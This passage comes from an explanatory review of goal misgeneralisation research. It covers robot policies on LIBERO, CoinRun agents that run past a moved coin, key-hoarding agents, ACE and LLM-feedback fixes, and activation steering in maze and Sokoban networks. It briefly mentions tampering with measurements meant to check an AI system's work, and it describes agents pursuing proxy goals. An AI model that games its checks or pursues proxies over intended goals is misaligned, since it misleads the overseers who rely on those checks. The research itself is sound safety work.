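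A policy can also score better overall while doing worse on one kind of change. Yu and colleagues compared a JAM policy with an earlier model that has the same architecture but learned to generate images. JAM averaged 80% over all seven kinds of change, compared with 65% for the earlier model, but its success rate with new arm poses was 49%, compared with 55%.

### Training on rearranged scenes

Singh and Kanjilal attacked the problem by rearranging the demonstrations themselves. Their method cuts each recording into phases, such as approaching, grasping or placing, and links each phase to one object. It then moves the object and carries the hand's path along with it. If T stands for a position and orientation, the new pose of the hand is

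$$\tilde{T}_{\text{hand}} = \tilde{T}_{\text{object}}\, T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\, T_{\text{hand}},$$

where the tilde marks the new scene. The last two factors give the hand's pose as seen from the object, and the first puts that relative pose back into the world. A hand that approached a mug from the side of its handle still does so after the mug has moved and turned. The method runs every new path in the simulator and keeps it only if it meets the task's success condition. In about 70% of attempts, the objects may land anywhere within reach. This produced 132,610 training runs.

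The policy, RageVLA, also has a separate perception stage that turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions, with a typical error under 3 mm. It succeeded in 59% of LIBERO-PRO episodes with exchanged objects, compared with 21% for π0.5 on the leaderboard. In episodes with a new task, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 1% for π0.5, though 26% is a fairer comparison given the rerun described above. Singh and Kanjilal measured RageVLA's scores themselves, from a single training run.

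Exchanged positions are hardly out of distribution for RageVLA. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but the random placement they used in training can produce the same arrangements. RageVLA's score therefore shows what broad training coverage can achieve rather than how the policy handles arrangements unlike those it was trained on. Training did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and RageVLA did worse when these changed. With restyled objects, its success rate on the Long suite was 45%, compared with 92% for π0.5.

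They also moved the target object by set distances in the Object suite and ran π0.5 through the same test. The x and y axes run along the two sides of the table, and each cell covers 200 episodes.

| Target moved by | π0.5, x axis | π0.5, y axis | RageVLA, x axis | RageVLA, y axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
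| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7.0% | 86.5% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 44.5% | 26.0% |

Some of these starts are impossible, like the Breakout games with a horizontal ball. In half of the episodes at 35 cm, the object was out of reach, the basket was off the table or the episode failed to load. In the possible episodes, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time along one axis and 52% along the other, while π0.5 still scored zero. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new data from that of the object list, because RageVLA has both and π0.5 has neither.

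### Feeding the policy false positions

A policy trained on so many layouts could have memorised a movement for each. To test this, Singh and Kanjilal left the camera images unchanged and gave every object on the list the position and orientation of another object. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in LIBERO's original layouts, where a memorised movement should work best, and from 96.5% to 3% in layouts with exchanged objects.

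Removing the list did not lower the success rate in the original layouts, but lowered it to 69% in the exchanged ones. False positions therefore did far more harm than having no list, which is good evidence that the list steers the arm. The success rate does not show whether the arm moved competently to the false position or wavered because the list contradicted the camera, since both would count as failures. Recording where the hand closed would distinguish the two.

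Randomising positions removes only one of the regularities that a policy can learn from demonstrations. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a real robot arm to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm, with the objects in varied starting positions. The policy π0.5 was nearly perfect at both tasks but failed when told to rotate the banana. In the demonstrations, each movement had always been paired with the same object, even though the positions varied. A policy that receives the skill and the object as separate inputs handled new pairings much more reliably in its developers' own tests.

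### Learning without demonstrations

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, a preprint from November 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The model receives camera images, reasons in text, and gives the next pose for the hand. It receives new images after the arm moves. The reward is 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise. Like the learner that has an expert label the states it reaches, the model trains on situations that its own actions have led to.

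The reasoning model's success rate on unchanged LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, still well below the 96.9% that π0.5 reaches after imitating demonstrations. On LIBERO-PRO, the reasoning model did better than π0.5 when objects were exchanged or the task was new. It succeeded in 57.5% and 57.4% of those episodes, respectively, about 17 points below its score on unchanged LIBERO. π0.5 stayed far ahead when objects were restyled or instructions were reworded.

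Tang and colleagues scored their own model but took the π0.5 figures from earlier work, including 0.75% on new tasks, so the doubt about which instruction π0.5 received applies here too. They suggest that reasoning about the task, rather than imitating demonstrations, may explain the difference. The two models also differ in size, pretraining and how often they pause for a new observation, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. Their model still depended on its usual starting pose, even though it had learned from its own attempts. Of all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, a new arm pose lowered its success rate the most, by 36.5 points, or about half.

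Systems that write programs may do better than any of these policies. Singh and Kanjilal cite ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a control program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE comes close to full success on exchanged objects and new tasks. Its developers used their own layouts and gave it depth measurements, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the policies.

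### Reaching for an object that is not there

When a robot arm reaches for the place where a bottle used to stand and grasps nothing, the policy may only be able to repeat a recorded movement, which is a capability failure, or it may be steering towards that place as a proxy for the bottle, which is goal misgeneralisation. The episodes that Zhou and colleagues describe fit both explanations, because the arm started in its usual pose, and a recorded movement from there would also end at the old place.

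LIBERO-Plus tested policies by changing only the arm's starting pose and leaving the target in its usual place. A policy that could steer to that place from a new pose should often have succeeded, but π0 succeeded only 6% of the time and OpenVLA 3.5%. This suggests that capability failure is a better explanation than goal misgeneralisation for these two models. Training on fifty demonstrations of one layout is also less varied than the training that Langosco and colleagues consider a precondition for goal misgeneralisation.

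The results for π0.5 are less clear. It picked up and delivered about 60% of objects placed 14 cm from their usual position. A policy that repeated a fixed movement or reached for a fixed place could not do this, unless the hand can pick up objects well away from where it was heading. π0.5 apparently uses what it sees to correct its course over short distances, but it corrects less the farther an object is from its usual position.

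An experiment could settle this by removing the bottle and starting the arm from many different poses. If the policy steers toward the bottle's old location, the hand would close there from most starting poses, but if it repeats recorded changes in the hand's position, the hand would miss by about the distance the start had been moved. If the commands are absolute positions, even a replay that ignores sensor input would end at the old location, so the test would need such a replay as a baseline. Pushing the hand off course during the approach, or putting an obstacle in its way, would then show whether the policy corrects for disturbances.

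LIBERO-PRO could provide more evidence by also checking, when two objects swap positions, whether the arm delivered the object now in the target's old place. If the arm did so in 90% of episodes, the policy would be reliably producing a specific wrong end state. A memorised movement could not easily explain this if the arm's starting pose also varied. If the arm rarely delivered either object, there would be little reason to say the policy has a goal.

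The banana test could produce a clearer case than a hand that grasps at air. If a policy told to rotate the banana instead moved it back 5 cm from wherever it lay, it would have had to find the banana and carry out a complete skill on it, so incompetence at handling the object could not explain the error.

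## A platform game in which the coin is moved

Memorised movements could explain why a robot hand closes on empty air, but they are a less likely explanation in the game CoinRun, because agents train on thousands of generated levels with different layouts. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built the game to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the left of the level, gets past monsters, buzzsaws and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues tested what a trained agent does when the coin is somewhere else in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). This was an early version of a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, which added the network tests described below.

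### Two ways to miss the coin

Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. They then placed the coin at random in spots the agent could reach. They counted a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and a goal failure if it reached the end but missed the coin. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as it had in training. It touched the coin only when it happened to run into it.

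For comparison, Langosco and colleagues also produced a capability failure in the same game, by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

The agent that ran past the coin arguably made no mistake, because the rewards it had received fitted both goals equally well, as with the mouse and the corner. Koch and colleagues accept this and regard it as the source of the difficulty, because realistic tasks are also likely to contain proxies for the intended goal. When two goals fit the rewards equally well, the biases of the learning method determine which one the agent learns. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to go right because this is a simple rule for choosing actions, even though a yellow coin is also easy to pick out in an image. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in one corner similarly learned to go to that corner.

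Sorting runs by where they end does not always show why an agent failed. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe a level in which the coin lies just in front of some monsters. Their trained agent stayed at the left and never approached. Koch and colleagues' rule would count this as getting stuck, but an agent that wanted the coin could have grabbed it before the monsters arrived, so the wrong goal contributed to the failure. Conversely, the rule would count an agent as having the wrong goal if it jumped for the coin, missed and carried on to the end.

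### Touching the coin by accident

An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins whatever its goal is. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and estimated how many coins it touches by accident by making the coin invisible. The agent still plays with its usual skills, but any contact with the coin is accidental. This is a better comparison than a policy that receives no observations, which would soon run into an obstacle. An agent could touch more coins than that policy just by staying alive longer.

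Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it collected coins only by chance on its way to the end. They averaged their results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. They used a different learning algorithm from Koch and colleagues, a network with memory, and far more training levels, so the tendency to ignore the coin does not depend on one way of training.

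Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder baseline, a policy that picks at random between moving right and jumping right. It got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and their trained agent got it in 59.1%. They point out that this small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. A baseline with an invisible coin would have removed that ambiguity. They also note that their scores differ considerably from those in the 2022 paper, and that one of its authors confirmed the baselines were different, so the percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

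### One coin in fifty

Koch and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time during training. Even 2% greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin in the test. One reader estimated from their plot that 2% cut these misses to about a third. He also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins rose. He suggested that a few random coins might teach the agent that going right is not enough, but not make it good at the alternative.

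Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels has a surprisingly large effect, because the agent has little to gain by changing its goal. Suppose an agent that always runs right touches half of the randomly placed coins by accident. It already succeeds in the 98% of episodes where the coin is at the end, if it survives, and in half of the rest. Seeking the coin can therefore raise its success rate in training by only about one percentage point. That was enough to change what the agent learned in CoinRun, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found in grid worlds that a small share of such levels is not always enough.

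Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin was moved instead of how often. In one of their training sets, the coin was always in the rightmost 20% of the level, at one of three evenly spaced positions. It was short of the end in about two-thirds of these levels, but never far from it. Agents trained this way found coins anywhere in the level. Moving the coin during training therefore helped when it was moved rarely but could be anywhere, and also when it was moved often but stayed near the end.

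### What the critic values and where the agent goes

PPO trains a network with two outputs: an actor, which chooses the next action, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the actor shifts towards actions that led to more reward than the critic estimated. After training, the critic does not affect what the agent does.

Koch and colleagues examined both outputs to learn what the agent valued. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the image affected the estimate most. The wall at the end of the level was at least as prominent in these maps as the coin. They caution that the maps alone do not rule out some role for the coin.

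In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues analysed a CoinRun agent in ordinary levels, where its critic appeared to respond favourably to the coin. Members of Koch's group later ran that published agent in levels with randomly placed coins, and it too ignored the coins, except when it ran into one by accident. A researcher who analysed the network only in familiar levels could easily have concluded that it had learned the intended goal.

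The critic's estimates suggest that the agent was trying to reach the wall. To test this, Koch and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent that valued the wall should have stayed there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued right through it, even though in a typical episode the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

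In ordinary levels, "get the coin", "get to the wall" and "move right" all describe the same run. Moving the coin rules out the first description, and opening the wall rules out the second for the actor, although it still fits the critic. A researcher who used the critic to infer the agent's goal would have made the wrong prediction all 114 times. The mismatch could matter even when the critic is right, since, as Koch and colleagues point out, an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of each state.

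Speaking of "the" goal of this network is therefore misleading. Strictly, the critic has no goal either, since it only predicts reward. Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour, and they do not assume that the network represents the goal anywhere. In this sense, "reach the end of the level" describes the agent well as long as the level ends in a solid wall, and "move right" describes it well in a wider range of levels.

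"Move right" also specifies a direction rather than a goal state, and in ordinary levels the wall determines where the agent stops. The level itself is therefore part of the reason agents converge on the right-hand end, much as some simulated robots settle into similar poses because their bodies are stable.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

In CoinRun, the proxy and the intended goal coincide in every training level. Koch and colleagues also tested a proxy that is a means to the intended goal. They used Keys and Chests, a maze game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent picks up keys and uses one to open each chest it reaches. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels have the reverse.

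In a training level with three keys and six chests, the agent can open only three chests, so every key is worth collecting, and chests are easy to find. In a test level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this goal because an agent comes across keys more often than it earns rewards, and because collecting keys was correlated with reward in training.

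They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but people mostly want things that used to help them do that, such as rich food. When rich food became plentiful, the same desire began to cause obesity.

A reader of the experiment suggested that the agent may collect all the keys and then open all the chests, which also fits its behaviour. If so, it ends with every chest open, as intended, and a yes/no condition on the final state would not detect anything wrong. Its only fault would be taking longer than necessary. Training did penalise delay, by making each reward worth 0.1% less for every step the agent took to reach it, but a detour of 100 steps would reduce the reward for a chest by only about 10%.

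One observation is harder to reconcile with the milder description. The top right of the screen shows pictures of the keys the agent is holding. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures and left chests unopened. It already had the keys, so reaching the pictures could not have helped it open anything.

A stricter test would set a time limit long enough to open every chest but too short to collect every key first. An agent whose goal was to open chests and that could adapt its route would skip the spare keys. In an online discussion of Barnett's proposal, one participant suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. Such a comparison would strengthen Koch and colleagues' evidence, which consists of their description of the runs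 and a much lower reward in the test levels.

### Learning several rewards and choosing between them

Placing some coins at random during training works if the designer knows which feature to vary and can still reward the agent when it varies. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards in the new levels. Their method, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), belongs to Aligned AI, a British company that Armstrong founded with Rebecca Gorman, another of the paper's authors. It has four stages:

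1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and the method collects examples of situations that earned a reward and situations that did not. Each example contains the last two images, to show how the agent is moving, and a record of its action.
2. The agent explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right. It saves images from the first 50 steps of each level and receives no reward.
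3. ACE produces two candidate reward functions. Both fit the original examples, but they disagree about the new images. In CoinRun, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the one that shows success. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

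A "prudent" version trains the agent on the average of the two candidates instead of asking the person. Armstrong and colleagues tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Reached the coin | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
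| ACE with a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The improvement is real, but the best agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were deaths and how many were cases where the agent passed the coin. They do show one level in which the standard agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent turns back for the coin, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages. The ACE agent also had 100,000 steps of extra practice in the new levels, but that is only 0.05% of the 200 million steps in the original training, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

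Armstrong and colleagues claim that their agent needs no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the prudent version, but the better-scoring version needs a person to choose once between two images, which is very little information. Both versions need to see the new kind of level before the test. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many example levels, and that the company hoped eventually to need none.

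The method also depends on having the right candidate goals. Levels with moved coins separate "get the coin" from "go right", but not from "get the yellow thing". If neither candidate matches what the designer wants, choosing between them cannot fix the problem.

The 2023 paper treats ACE as proprietary and does not explain how it finds its candidates. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe the method in full for classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into two classes. In the training data they consider, two features always occur together, such as a dog's breed and the snow behind it. ACE trains two classifiers to agree on those data. It then finds the new, unlabelled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. With 1,000 new images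 and an assumed disagreement rate of at least 10%, ACE would pick the 50 images most likely to be labelled "yes" by the first classifier and "no" by the second, and the 50 most likely to be labelled the other way round.

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with two similar methods on six collections of images and texts, varying the share of new examples on which the two features disagreed. When they set ACE to assume at least 10% disagreement, it did best if the true share was 10%, and its accuracy fell as the share rose. When they set it to assume at least 50%, it did best at 50% and above but poorly below that. A user therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often the features disagree in the new examples, and they propose a way to get one without labels. To score the methods, they used the true labels to decide which classifier had learned which feature, much as the person in the CoinRun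 experiment decided which reward was right.

They also used ACE to detect tampering with the measurements meant to check an AI system's work, and it performed competitively. Since 2023, ACE has been tested more widely as a way of training classifiers, but it does not appear to have had a comparable test on agents in other games.

### Asking a language model which run is better

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had the language model GPT-4 supply the missing judgement. They tested this in the cheese maze rather than CoinRun. During training, the cheese appeared at random within a region in the top right corner. They varied the region's size from 1, where the cheese was always in the same place, to 10.

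The researchers trained each agent for 50 million steps with the ordinary reward, then paused training. They described the task to GPT-4, showed it examples from 300 runs, and asked how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the point that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, collected 158 runs, and formed 1,800 pairs from them. They had GPT-4 choose the better run in each pair. Its choices were biased toward the second run, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

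From these preferences they trained a model of reward. For two runs ω₁ and ω₂, the model estimates the probability that GPT-4 prefers ω₁ as

$$\hat{P}(\omega_1 \succ \omega_2) = \frac{e^{R(\omega_1)}}{e^{R(\omega_1)} + e^{R(\omega_2)}},$$

where R(ω) is the learned reward added up over the run. Two runs with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities match GPT-4's choices. The agent then trained for another 25 million steps in its original mazes, with the learned reward in place of the ordinary one.

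The new agents found randomly placed cheese more often than ordinary agents at seven of the ten region sizes and equally often at the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1 because the agent returned to mazes in which the cheese never left the corner, so it would have learned the same thing from a reward for reaching the cheese as from a reward for reaching the corner. The gain shrank in large regions because ordinary agents already learned to look for the cheese there. When the researchers averaged the learned reward with the ordinary one, the benefit disappeared in regions smaller than 4.

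GPT-4 could supervise a task it could hardly do itself. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of them needing three moves or fewer, but it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples. Half of those paths reached it, so guessing would have scored 50%. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as promising for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, but they stated in the prompt that the mouse was supposed to get to the cheese, so GPT-4 did not have to work out the intended goal. Like the person choosing between two images, GPT-4 passed on information about the designer's intention that the training rewards had left out.

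A harder test would use a goal that the designer could not state so easily, or a proxy that GPT-4 did not notice. All the published evidence on the method appears to come from this one maze task.

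## A maze solver drawn to the corner where the cheese used to be

The maze task in which GPT-4 compared the mouse's runs comes from an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In the original game, every level is a new maze and the cheese can be anywhere in it. They instead put the cheese in the top-right corner of every training maze, trained an agent on 100,000 of these mazes with PPO, and then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

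The mazes all differ, so a memorised route cannot explain this behaviour, just as it could not in CoinRun. This is another case of goal misgeneralisation.

### A proxy that is only roughly right

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a top-right region, as Nait El Barj and Sautory later did, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. In any region larger than 1, a mouse that goes to the corner and stops will usually miss the cheese. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the researchers were surprised that agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

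Simplicity may be part of the reason, as with going right in CoinRun, but the shape of the mazes probably contributes too. They contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and its routes to the corner and to cheese near the corner usually overlap for most of their length. Heading for the corner is therefore the right move at nearly every step. Overshooting reduces the reward only slightly, because delay carries the same small penalty as in Keys and Chests.

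During training, a mouse can earn almost the full reward by going to the corner region first and turning towards the cheese once it is near. Such a mouse learns very little about what to do when the cheese is far from the corner. Some researchers have tried to fix this by training agents on the mazes where they do worst.

### Predicting where the mouse will go

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a region of size 5. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept only those where the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. That left 5,239 runs, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Because the cheese was never on the way to the corner, few of these successes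 are likely to be accidents like those in CoinRun, although a mouse that reached the corner and kept wandering could still have come across the cheese.

They then tried to predict each outcome with logistic regression, which gives each feature of a maze a weight and adds up the results to estimate the probability of a yes or a no. Always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Using three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%:

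- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered prediction accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others left accuracy just under 82%.

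The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is odd, since the mouse cannot walk through walls and would count only steps if it maximised its reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. However, this effect is the least certain of the three. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, and leaving out the straight-line one lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on agents trained with regions of size 3 to 15. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to pursue cheese that was far from the corner or many steps from the decision square, but a longer straight-line distance from that square made pursuit less likely in only nine. Agents trained with regions of size 1 or 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

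The success rate of 71.4% also depends on the choice of mazes. The mazes vary in size, and in a small one the cheese cannot be far from the corner. The same agent would probably have a lower rate if tested only on the largest mazes.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

A neural network processes an image in layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. About halfway through the maze network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 by 16 values that correspond to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 in which the high values follow the cheese when it moves.

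To check whether these channels affect where the mouse goes, the researchers replaced the values in all 11 with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information about the maze.

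They then edited the activations by hand. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in a single channel, to +5.5 was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere.

To measure how well this worked across a whole maze, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For a direct route of t steps to the target, they computed

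$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the mouse takes the correct move at step i. This is an average probability per step, so that long and short routes are comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are not success rates. A mouse that made the correct move with probability 0.9 at every step would complete a 20-step route without a detour only 12% of the time. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also respond to cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

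The edits could not send the mouse everywhere, and they worked less well the farther the target was from the route between the bottom-left start and the top-right corner. An online account of the work, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the single edit as reliable for targets in the upper right and less reliable elsewhere. In an online discussion, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 values would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time, but he had not run the statistics.

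The edits suggest that the network's later layers give more weight to cheese near the mouse's usual route. The researchers used the same value of +5.5 wherever they placed the target, but the mouse followed it less often when it was far from that route. This counts against the idea that real cheese far from the corner fails to attract the mouse because the network barely detects it.

### Hiding the cheese or removing the desire for it

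These edits may not change the mouse's goal. The 11 channels may only record where the cheese is, in which case editing them gives the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations for a maze with the cheese and without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector while the mouse was in the maze, the mouse was much less likely to head for the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting it therefore seems to hide the cheese at one location rather than reduce a general desire for cheese. In a few mazes, though, the mouse behaved differently from when there was really no cheese.

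The researchers made a second vector by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get farther into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. This is harder to explain as a false belief about cheese, though it could still be a false belief about the maze, such as that a path to the corner exists. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and adding the cheese vector did not make it more likely to go to the cheese. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse both more likely to go to the corner and less likely to go to the cheese, which suggests that the two tendencies depend on at least partly separate computations.

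### Several goals in one network

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. This is unsurprising with a training region of size 5. Going to the top right brings the mouse close to the cheese, and going to nearby cheese earns the reward. Both tendencies help in nearly every training maze and rarely conflict, so we should expect training to keep both. They conflict only when the cheese is far from the corner, and then the maze layout largely determines which one the mouse follows.

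The end state also depends on where the mouse starts. In one maze, Mini and colleagues mapped the mouse's preferred move at every square. Near the cheese it went to the cheese, and elsewhere it followed a path towards the top right that stopped short of the corner. The network has no memory of earlier steps, so its next move depends only on the current image. A mouse restarted closer to the cheese may therefore finish there, even if it would have gone past the turning to the cheese on its usual route. In Flint's terms, such a maze has two basins of attraction, and start-state robustness with respect to the cheese measures roughly how much of the maze lies in the cheese's basin.

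The mouse's behaviour fits either two separate goals, cheese and corner, or a single goal that compromises between them and takes distance into account. The edits favour the two-goal description, since the researchers could change one tendency without reversing the other. Neither "go to the corner" nor "go to the cheese" alone describes this agent correctly.

A network can also store several targets in the same channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network trained on Heist, the game from which Keys and Chests was adapted. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks on the way to a gem. When the experimenters removed the locks and put each object in a separate arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still took the blue key first 93% of the time,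 although the order no longer served any purpose.

Most channels in this network responded to every object, but at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key, but only 52% of the time. The thesis explains that activations normally rise as the agent collects objects, so raising them all may imitate a later stage of the game. It also cautions that an edit can reliably redirect an agent without using the agent's normal way of choosing.

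### Reading a planned route in Sokoban

In the maze, the edits changed where the mouse was going but did not reveal a planned route. Researchers have found planned routes in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agents' network, a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, processes each image several times before acting and keeps a memory between moves. The agents learned by trial and error, without being given a model of how the game works.

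Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read the routes with linear probes, which are classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before its first move, so the agent was apparently improving its plan while it waited.

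To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. The agent normally took the short one. They used the probes' weights to edit the activations, marking the squares of the short route as ones the agent would never use and directing the agent towards the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

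| What the edit redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits of similar size sometimes worked, so the comparison with them matters, particularly for boxes in the first layer. In the third layer, the difference from random edits is very large for both kinds of route.

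In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plans in a similar network without probes. They identified 59 "path channels", each of which stands for a direction. A high value at a square means that the agent or a box will move that way from there. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 of them chosen at random still lowered the share by 41.3%.

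The network builds its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, and another route can then take over. In one level, the researchers reversed the negative values near a wall, and the network planned a route straight through it.

They also used this mechanism to get the agent to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although all its training levels were 10 by 10. They made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They also had to replace the part of the network that chooses the next move, because it works only at the original size. Even so, this suggests the original agent's difficulty with such a large level was at least partly a capability failure, since strengthening its planning was enough to get it to the same kind of goal state.

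Taufeeque and colleagues claim that this agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal search. They note that what it values differs slightly from its training reward. The reward falls by 0.1 for each step, but the path channels do not represent route length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. They used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

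Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimiser depends on how strict the definition is. It constructs, rejects and chooses between routes, which is a form of search. But if a mesa-optimiser must score complete plans against an explicit objective, the evidence is weaker, because the network prefers short routes only because they form faster. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and that a mesa-optimiser can pursue the intended goal.

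### What end states leave out

Bush and colleagues' edited agent still put every box on a target, so a record of end states would not distinguish an agent that followed its own plan from one that followed a plan the experimenters had given it. Looking inside the network can also help when the end state does change. A mouse that finishes in the corner may not have registered the cheese, or may have registered it and gone to the corner anyway. Researchers can use the cheese-tracking channels to investigate which happened.

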